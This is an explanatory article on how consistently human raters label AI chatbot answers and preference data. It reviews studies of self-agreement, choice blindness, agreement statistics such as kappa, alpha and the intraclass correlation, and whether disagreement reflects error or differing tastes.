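The first link is the weakest because the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, with much less from those who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, and outsiders could test several of them on public models. For example, the validating style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral factual questions. But a company might deliberately design its chatbot to behave that way, so finding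 the pattern wouldn't reveal the cause. The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires the companies' records of who labelled what and when. Even then, a change in the prompts or instructions could produce the same trend, so a convincing test would have to vary raters' exposure while keeping the comparisons the same.

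## When the same rater gives different answers

Even a rested, conscientious rater may judge the same answer differently a week later. Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same item again.

### Hidden repeats

The usual way to measure a rater's consistency is to mix items they have already labelled in with new ones, without telling them which are repeats. The repeats should be well separated from the originals, because a rater who recognises an item may copy the earlier label. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That still gives only a rough estimate. If a rater gives the same label on 16 of 20 repeats, the estimated consistency is 80%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points.

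Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of how AI writing overuses the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase in academic papers as "legitimate", "annoying" or "unsure". Each relabelled 80 uses without knowing which were repeats. One kept the same label for 61 (76%) and the other for 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

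The direction of the changes helps separate random error from drift. The first reader said the phrase annoyed them more the more they saw it. If that had shifted their labels, the repeats should have moved mostly towards "annoying", but three moved that way and four moved the other way. The second reader marked 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch. That could be chance or a change of standard, and the repeats can't show which, because each one was in the same batch as its original.

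The time between ratings also affects what a changed answer means. After an hour, a different answer is probably a slip or a close call, but after several months the rater may have changed their mind for good reasons. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "negotiation" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth. The labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, not far above chance.

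Shvets had designed the seven categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the result. In two of the myths, the same labels tended to reappear one step earlier or later in the story, which looks more like uncertainty about the border between categories than random clicking. The result comes from one reader doing an unusual task with no right answer, but it shows that an expert who cares about the work can have very low self-agreement when the categories leave a lot to interpretation.

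In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers in the main archive of language-processing research. They found that researchers often report agreement between raters but rarely report self-agreement, which is how consistently a rater labels the same item when asked again. The team also ran experiments over time on four language tasks. People contradicted their own earlier labels often enough for the team to question the usual assumption that labels differ only between people.

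### A ceiling on agreement between raters

Low self-agreement also limits how far different raters can agree. Suppose a rater has a usual answer to a two-way question but slips one time in ten. Two of their labels for the same item match if both are the usual answer (81% of the time) or both are slips (1%), so their self-agreement is 82%. A second rater with the same opinions and the same rate of slips will also match the first 82% of the time, so the two will appear to disagree on almost one item in five.

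More generally, suppose each label is an independent draw from a rater's own mix of answers to that item. Then agreement between two raters can't exceed the geometric mean of their self-agreement, s₁ and s₂:

agreement between raters ≤ √(s₁ × s₂)

For the two readers of "rather than", the ceiling is √(0.76 × 0.84), or 80%. They agreed on 74% of the uses. So up to 20 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement could come from each reader's own inconsistency, and the rest from a difference in taste.

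The overall figure understates how much the readers disagreed about which uses of the phrase were annoying, because most uses were plainly legitimate and they agreed on those easily. One reader marked 91 uses as annoying and the other marked 66, but only 19 were marked by both. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that each reader was far more consistent with themselves on this label than with the other reader, so they did find different uses annoying. A developer who wants to know whether raters disagree with each other or are just inconsistent needs to compare each rater's agreement with themselves to the agreement between raters, on the labels that matter.

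Self-agreement doesn't show why a rater wavers. If a rater always gives the same answer on 64% of two-way items and flips a coin each time on the other 36%, half of the coin-flip items will match by luck. The rater's self-agreement is then 64% plus 18%, or 82%, the same as for a rater who slips one time in ten. High self-agreement doesn't show that the labels are right either, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will score 100%.

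### One greeting, three scores

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to some questions changed almost at random. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is an opinion that a person forms when asked, based on whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change if different ones come to mind next time.

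Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on 100-point scales. Neither project had planned hidden repeats, so the team used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

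The clearest cases are 44 pairs from PRISM in which the same person scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The team sorted the pairs into four classes, from no real preference to a genuine one.

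| Class | What lies behind the score | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | The reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view, not yet firm | A chatbot agreeing that leaders of insurrections aren't good people: 63, 85 | 1 |

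The classes call for different treatment. If a rater would choose answer A over B three times out of four because they weigh different real merits each time, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. If the rater has a non-attitude, there is no preference for the model to learn. If the choice depends on the prompt's phrasing, the model may learn to reward that phrasing.

But it is hard to tell from the scores which class a case belongs to. The team sorted the cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. The person who scored "Hi there!" may have consistently thought the reply was fine but had no consistent way of turning "fine" into a number. It could be 50 for "nothing special" or 100 for "nothing wrong". If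 so, they might be consistent in a preference comparison, which doesn't require a number.

Context could explain other cases. One person scored the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" at 100 and then at 50, but may have been scoring the advice that came before it. Inattention is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass easy checks and still skim the rest, as the last section explained.

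The overall rates are weaker evidence than the 44 cases. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, raters gave different scores to different answers, as they should. The team also doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that large swings happen but can't be used to calculate how often raters agree with themselves.

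Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of the similar pairs they rated, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. In a later check with the same similarity threshold, the team found that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The 56% probably comes from this much larger pool, which must contain many different answers to the same prompt.

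### Two ways to ask about a reactor

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the team lowered the similarity threshold from the 0.9 used for PRISM to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that in three pairs the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four they differed in how harmful they were.

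In one pair of equivalent prompts, the first asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms. The second asked for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Of the 91 people who rated both, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart.

The average score was 80 for the first prompt and 65 for the second, so raters tended to change their scores in the same direction. The alarms in the first prompt may have made an equally dangerous request sound worse, which would mean the wording caused a shared error. Or the prompts may not be equivalent, since a plan to maximise power output sounds more like ordinary engineering. With only seven pairs and one judge of equivalence, we can't tell which explanation is right.

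In another pair of prompts, the user asked how to take apart a commercial app to find security weaknesses, writing as a security researcher in one and as a student of the subject in the other. The average scores were almost identical, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Some raters scored the second prompt higher and others scored it lower, which is consistent with random error. Adding raters would give a stable average for the security question, but would only confirm the gap between the reactor prompts.

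The headline figure of 240 inconsistent observations combines the three equivalent pairs with four pairs in which scores ought to differ. In one of those four, the first prompt was about how a school records and shares grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps on pupils. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average, as the researcher had expected. The 240 include every such difference of 15 points or more. Among the equivalent pairs, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points. That is about 80 observations, so roughly two-thirds of the 240 come from pairs that the team considered different.

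### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that less consistent raters are more lenient, which would matter a great deal for safety training. When they split the PluriHarms raters into a more and a less consistent half, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. If the claim is right, the less consistent raters' errors won't cancel out, and adding more such raters won't help.

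The measure behind this claim isn't self-agreement. The team had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided that by the variance expected if they drew the same number of scores at random from everything the person had rated:

inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance of a random set

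A ratio near zero means the person scored everything in the theme about the same. A ratio of 1 means scores within the theme were no more alike than scores picked at random.

Without the division, a rater who scores everything near the top would look both consistent and strict. The division largely corrects for this, because that rater's scores would also vary little in a random set, so the ratio would be near 1. But it doesn't correct for a rater who scores everything *harmful* near the top.

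Suppose a theme contains two mild prompts and three severe ones. A strict rater scores all five at 90 and gives 10 only to harmless prompts, which make up a fifth of the dataset. This rater's variance within the theme is zero, so the ratio is zero, and their average score over the dataset is 74. A second rater gives 10 to the mild prompts and 90 to the severe ones, and uses each score for half of the dataset. This rater's variance within the theme is 1,920, compared with about 1,600 for five random prompts, so the ratio is 1.2. Their average score over the dataset is 50.

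Even if both of these raters repeated every score exactly when asked again, the strict one would still count as perfectly consistent under this measure, and the more discriminating one as more erratic than chance. In the team's own statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. This fits the idea that the ratio partly reflects how varied the prompts in a theme are. It doesn't prove that the correlation is an artefact, but repeating prompts would be a much better test.

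According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure may combine two comparisons. The team simulated panels of five raters and decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The summary doesn't give the total number of prompts. If there were 150, the 17 and 11 together would make 18.7%, while the 17 alone would make 11%.

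Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, because raters are almost evenly split on some prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how many of the flips are related to consistency. There are also no known correct answers for harm, so even if the consistent raters are stricter, they may be too strict. The team says nobody yet knows whether filtering out or down-weighting the inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

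### Defending an answer they didn't choose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold a preference just after stating it. The experiment adapts work on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced what they chose. In the original studies, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. People reacted immediately to only 13% of the swaps, and they went on to explain why they preferred a face they had turned down.

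Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 preference comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They read the start of a conversation and two AI answers side by side, and chose the better one. On some trials, Wu then showed them one answer on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu showed the answer they had rejected instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Of the 50 people, 39 didn't object to any.

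In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus became linked with Lucifer. The page then displayed the answer they had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, so the experiment didn't measure self-agreement, which Wu lists as future work. A person can choose for a good reason and forget the details a moment later, especially when the answers are unfamiliar and they have many more to read. The two answers could also be very similar, since Wu required only slightly more than a tenth of the text to differ.

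The written reasons are better evidence than the 91%. In 69 of the 200 trials, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, although the other answer was in front of them. In 42, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Among the reasons that fitted one answer and raised no objection, about three in five fitted the original. Many of these people evidently remembered something about why they had chosen as they did.

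Some participants may have noticed a swap without reporting it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that it wasn't the answer they had picked. A paid participant might assume they had misclicked, or decide that objecting wasn't worth the trouble. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who hadn't objected to any swaps at the time described the swapping.

Wu argues that the reason for the silence makes no difference, because someone who notices and doesn't object still leaves a corrupted label. This would be true if something altered labels after people gave them, but ordinarily the first click goes into training unchanged. The experiment is more relevant to projects that ask raters to confirm or explain their choices. Raters who misclick and are then asked why they preferred that answer may well give a convincing reason, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the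 label was deliberate.

One other result does suggest that many of the preferences were weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when coin flips would give 50%. They may have wavered or firmly disagreed with the labels, and finding out which would again require asking each person about the same pairs more than once. Misinforming people about what they chose also risks changing their later choices. In earlier work that Wu cites, people who were given a face they had not chosen were more likely to prefer that face later.

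### Order, layout and anchoring

The same rater can label an item differently depending on the time, where the item falls among the others, and the screen they use, even when their opinions stay the same. *Noise* calls this variation "occasion noise".

Position on the screen is the simplest example. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

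Developers can't detect a rater's bias toward one side by repeating pairs in the same layout. For example, a rater might have a clear preference on 70% of pairs and choose the right-hand answer on the other 30%. This rater's self-agreement would be 100% if the developer repeated the pairs unchanged, but 70% if the developer swapped the sides.

The effect on the test result depends on where the developer places the answers. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and the new one's answers always appear on the right. The new chatbot wins all of the close calls and half of the rest, for a total of 65%, and other raters with this habit would give it the same advantage. If the developer randomises the sides, each chatbot wins half the time on average. Position still influences the rater as much as before, but the error no longer favours either chatbot.

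The order of items can change a rater's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues included older papers in their sample partly because how readily people apply a category depends on how common it is in what they see. A rater may pass a mildly worrying prompt after reading 30 dangerous ones, but flag it after reading 30 recipes. The "rather than" study tested for a short-lived effect of this kind by checking whether readers marked more of the next five uses as annoying after an especially blatant example. Both readers marked fewer of those uses as annoying than they did otherwise (9% compared with 11% for one, and 5% compared with 9% for the other). With only six blatant examples, though, the test could easily have missed an effect.

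Anchoring means that a number someone has just seen or given pulls the next one towards it. Suppose each score moves a quarter of the way towards the previous score. An answer the rater would otherwise score 60 gets 50 after an answer scored 20, and 67.5 after one scored 90. The 17.5-point gap would count as an inconsistency under Ghafouri and colleagues' rule, although the rater's opinion of the answer hasn't changed. A preference comparison avoids this problem because the rater doesn't give a number. But switching formats can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues point to experiments in which people chose A over B and then gave B the higher score.

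Adding more raters can reduce these effects only if the circumstances differ between raters. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, a given answer follows a terrible one for some raters and an excellent one for others, so the effects partly cancel. If everyone works through the same list, item 40 always follows item 39, and each new rater's label is distorted in the same way.

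## When different raters disagree

When two people label the same answer differently, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have understood the question differently, or they may want different things from a chatbot. Developers usually combine all these cases into one statistic, inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give an item the same label.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

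The simplest such statistic is percentage agreement. If two raters make the same 100 preference comparisons and pick the same answer in 63 of them, their agreement is 63%. But two raters choosing at random would agree on about 50.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with Pe, the agreement that would arise by chance if each rater kept their own mix of labels but handed them out at random:

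κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If both raters pick A half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.63 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.26, so the raters are about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as when one rater chooses "slightly better" and the other "much better".

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, with only five answers in common. They agree on 91% of answers, because most are plainly safe. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is 0.05.

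Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, with scores as well as categories, and when some raters have skipped items. In the example of 100 comparisons, alpha is 1 − 0.37/0.5025, which is 0.26 again. For two raters with no missing labels, kappa and alpha are nearly equal when the raters use each label at the same rate as each other. But if one picks A 70% of the time, the other picks it 30% of the time, and they agree on half the pairs, kappa is 0.14 and alpha is about zero. This example is an exception to the claim in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, that kappa and alpha are equivalent for two raters with no missing labels.

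James also recommends reporting a confidence interval. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.26 runs from about 0.07 to 0.45.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater finds it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

This gives a = 0.755, so a kappa as low as 0.26 is consistent with two raters who are each right about three times in four. The equation has a second solution, 0.245, because two raters who are each right only about a quarter of the time would agree equally often.

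If the raters' errors are not independent, the calculation fails. On the 37 pairs where the raters differ, exactly one of them is right. On the other 63 they are both right or both wrong, and the labels don't show which. Their average accuracy could be anywhere from 18.5% to 81.5%. At 90% agreement the range is 5% to 95%, and at 100% agreement it is 0% to 100%. Higher agreement widens the range in both directions, so a developer can't infer accuracy from agreement without some outside check on the shared errors. James warns that tight deadlines may raise agreement by making people judge superficially.

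### Agreement rates in preference data

Most preference datasets have one label per item, so projects usually measure agreement on a small sample that they label more than once. The best-known figures are dated, since they describe models from 2020 to 2022. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters picked the same summary as its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

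*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right 75.5% of the time. But if the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 66% of the time. Anthropic had selected its main crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

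Later figures are in a similar range. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four labels per pair and found 67% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed more about harmlessness than about helpfulness. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had students relabel part of the Anthropic data. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collected new ratings of answers from PRISM.

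| Data | Year | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2020 (history) | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2020 (history) | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 2022 (history) | Raters with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 2022 (history) | Raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 2022 (history) | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
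| *HREF* | 2024 | Raters with each other | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | 2024 | Students with each other | 70% helpfulness, 86% harmlessness |
| Anthropic pairs, relabelled | 2025 | Students with each other, ties allowed | 59% (weighted kappa 0.40) |
| PRISM answers, as text | 2026 | Raters with each other, ties allowed | Alpha 0.22 |

Ranking these projects by percentage agreement would be misleading because their chance agreement differs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could answer "no preference", so their chance agreement was about 36%, compared with 50% for a two-way choice. Their 59% agreement gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.36, higher than the 0.26 for 63% agreement on a two-way choice.

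Factual coding differs from choosing between poems because raters who disagree can consult a document. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues read research papers and filled in 26 fields about how each paper had collected its human labels. Two people working separately agreed 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. Alpha was above 0.8 for clearly defined fields such as pay, but lower where the readers had to interpret a vague description, for example of the raters' expertise. The two then discussed their disagreements and called in a third person if they couldn't reach a consensus.

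Kunilovskaya and colleagues also had an AI model extract the same details from 1,603 papers. Many reported no agreement values, especially those that used the labels to evaluate models.

### How many raters a reliable score needs

Broukhim and colleagues recruited 106 people to judge pairs of answers to 100 PRISM prompts. Half read the answers and half heard them in a computer-generated voice. Each person scored 20 pairs by moving a slider, which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. After exclusions, each answer had about nine scores in each format.

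The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of about nine raters it was 0.74 and 0.81. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, reproduces these figures:

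reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. If the total variance of a single score is 1, then r of it reflects the answer and 1 − r is noise. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves r unchanged and divides the noise variance by k, if the noise is independent between raters. The answer's share of the variance is then r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which is the formula rearranged. By convention, 0.5 counts as moderate reliability, 0.75 as good and 0.9 as excellent.

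| Target reliability | Raters per answer, text | Raters per answer, audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 20 |

These numbers are imprecise. The 95% interval for the reliability of one text rater runs from 0.17 to 0.30, so reaching 0.75 might take about 7 to 15 raters. A task with clearer instructions or bigger differences between answers would need fewer.

The formula also treats anything the raters have in common as signal. In this experiment, longer answers got higher scores, and the effect was stronger in text. If raters add points for length regardless of content, the formula counts those points as a real difference between the answers, so reliability goes up even though the scores are biased.

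Broukhim and colleagues' data show that two panels can each give reliable ratings and still disagree. The text panel and the audio panel picked the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of the pairs must have been near-ties, since the panels agreed more often when the gap between the average scores was larger. But the effect of the format also varied from prompt to prompt by more than noise would explain, so each panel's reliable ratings partly reflected whether its members were reading or listening.

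The most useful result for one-shot labels may come from a resampling exercise by Broukhim and colleagues. They had AI models score the same answers that people had rated, then checked how often a single human rating picked the same winner as the full human panel. It did so 76–78% of the time when the AI scores for the two answers were far apart, but only 49–52% of the time, about chance, when they were close. The researchers suggest two raters for pairs with a wide gap and three for the rest. This would save money, but if people and AI models share a mistake about a pair, the gap will be wide and fewer people will rate it.

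### The same 720 items in two formats

Raters might disagree because some items are inherently ambiguous. If so, they should disagree on the same items however a developer asks about them. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 720 items from the Anthropic data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They recruited 33 computer science students and gave each item to two of them. In one format, the student scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its own. In the other, the same student saw both answers, picked one or neither, and said how much better the chosen answer was. The students did the two formats at different times and in a different order.

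Neither direct comparison nor separate scoring produced clearly better agreement. When students compared the answers directly, two of them made the same choice 59% of the time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out each student's choice from separate scores, two students agreed 54% of the time. If they also counted cases where one student had no preference as agreement, scoring did better, at 86% against 81%. This is evidence against the common belief that preference comparisons are more reliable than scores.

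The items the two students disagreed on changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the students' ratings were at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous in the scoring format and 13% in the comparison format, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

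That conclusion goes a little further than the data support, because the students never did the same format twice. A student's scores implied the same choice as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may come from the change of format, and some from the ordinary inconsistency found when raters unknowingly judge the same item twice. Either would change which items are listed as ambiguous. The lists also overlap about twice as much as random sets of the same size would, so some items probably are harder in any format. Having the same students repeat one format would show how much the list changes when the format stays the same.

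Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that removing the ambiguous items raised kappa from around 0.4 to over 0.6. Kappa is bound to rise when ambiguous items are defined as those raters disagreed about, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

There is better evidence that the wording of the question matters. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers asked which answer was better overall agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When asked separately about helpfulness and safety, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, and the researchers approved more of their labels. Some of the original disagreement presumably arose because people weighed helpfulness against safety differently, but most of it remained when the questions were separate.

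Agreement rates on different questions are hard to compare, because the mix of labels also differs. Raters in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but only 72% of the time on which of two answers was better. If each rater accepted 80% of the answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 84% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance, of only 0.50.

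### Error to remove, or differences to keep

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes two camps. One tries to resolve disagreement by taking a majority vote or discarding the items raters disagree on. The other keeps every rater's label and trains models on the distribution of labels. Plank belongs to the second camp and prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that two differing views can't both be right. A single correct label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank accepts that some differences are errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention, and says that telling them apart from the rest is an open problem.

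Resolving disagreement makes sense when a question has a correct answer. If one rater notices that a chatbot has invented a court case and another doesn't, it would be silly to treat both labels as equally valid. Majority voting takes little effort, but it gives the wrong label when most raters make the same mistake.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the first camp is wrong about the cause of disagreement in most preference data. The researchers studied two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref (kappa 0.268) and HelpSteer2 (kappa 0.389). Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the team excluded disagreements in which everyone thought the answers were about equal. The researchers then read samples of the remaining divergent pairs and recorded possible causes of the disagreement, allowing more than one per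 pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is much longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| Different layout | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| An answer contains a mistake or is garbled | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their examples are persuasive. For instance, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people could reasonably prefer either answer.

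But the team inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason to disagree will usually find one, even if a rater misclicked. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6). The amount of disagreement doesn't establish that raters' tastes differ either, because four raters who are each right 75.5% of the time, with independent errors, would split on 67% of two-way choices without any difference in taste. The best support for the team's view is a smaller group of pairs, 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, in which raters strongly preferred opposite answers, since people rarely feel strongly by accident.

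An example from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows how instructions can create this kind of split. Someone wrote online that they were anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without their mother and afraid of crying in front of their future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said the writer had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Their instructions were to consider both accuracy and how well a summary captured the essence of the post, with a note that there were no firm rules for trading one off against the other.

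The same project found that filtering its data generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help. This is evidence against routine filtering. But it doesn't prove that the dissenting labels were legitimate, because even a careless rater's labels contain some information, and discarding them shrinks the dataset.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to let legitimate differences show by not making raters choose one best answer. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged whether each of three AI answers to a prompt was acceptable. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. Training on only one of these would discard the other acceptable answers. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when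 Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

The 79% is weak evidence that participants considered the answers and found several acceptable, because indifference could produce a similar figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence, because many appealed to a coherent local or practical point of view. The study does identify how a forced choice can hide agreement. Two people who think both answers are fine may pick different ones, which a developer would record as a disagreement.

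### Observations that separate them

To tell whether raters disagree because of error or legitimate difference, a developer needs more than a second set of labels. The two explanations would lead to different results when the developer asks again, changes the question or supplies more information.

| Test | Random error | Unclear question | Different values or tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later, unannounced | Raters change their own answers | Raters mostly keep to their own reading | Raters mostly repeat their own answers |
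| Define the criterion or split the question | Little change | Disagreement falls | Disagreement remains |
| Point out a fact that someone missed | The rater who slipped corrects the label | Little change, unless it settles the meaning | Little change |
| Look at the rater's other labels | No pattern | Choices follow one meaning of the criterion | Choices follow a stable taste, such as for short answers |

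Raters can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, so the first test limits how much disagreement is left for the others to explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If raters agree with each other on 63% of pairs, that much inconsistency could account for up to 32 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement. The ten people chose the same answer again more often when they had first called it much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

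Asking raters the same question again can't show whether they disagree because the question is unclear or because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could answer consistently and share the same values, but still disagree because they are answering different questions. If so, the developer should fix the instructions, whereas a difference in values might call for models that adapt to the user. To find out which it is, the developer can ask raters what they took the word to mean, or give them several items that would be rated differently under each meaning.

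The last test can also be done statistically, by looking for patterns across many raters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language with more than 205,000 labels. They estimated how severe each rater was in general and how offensive each text was in general, then tested whether raters' traits and the texts' wording explained the remaining variation. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect on its own. Some traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Random error wouldn't produce such a pattern. But the patterns varied a lot between datasets, and finding none wouldn't prove that the differences were noise, since they could depend on something about the raters that nobody recorded.

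A rater who consistently differs from others may be making the same mistake each time, such as believing the more confident answer. Clearer instructions may not change this habit. When the question has a right answer, the developer has to compare the labels with that answer, or with the work of someone who has taken the time to check.

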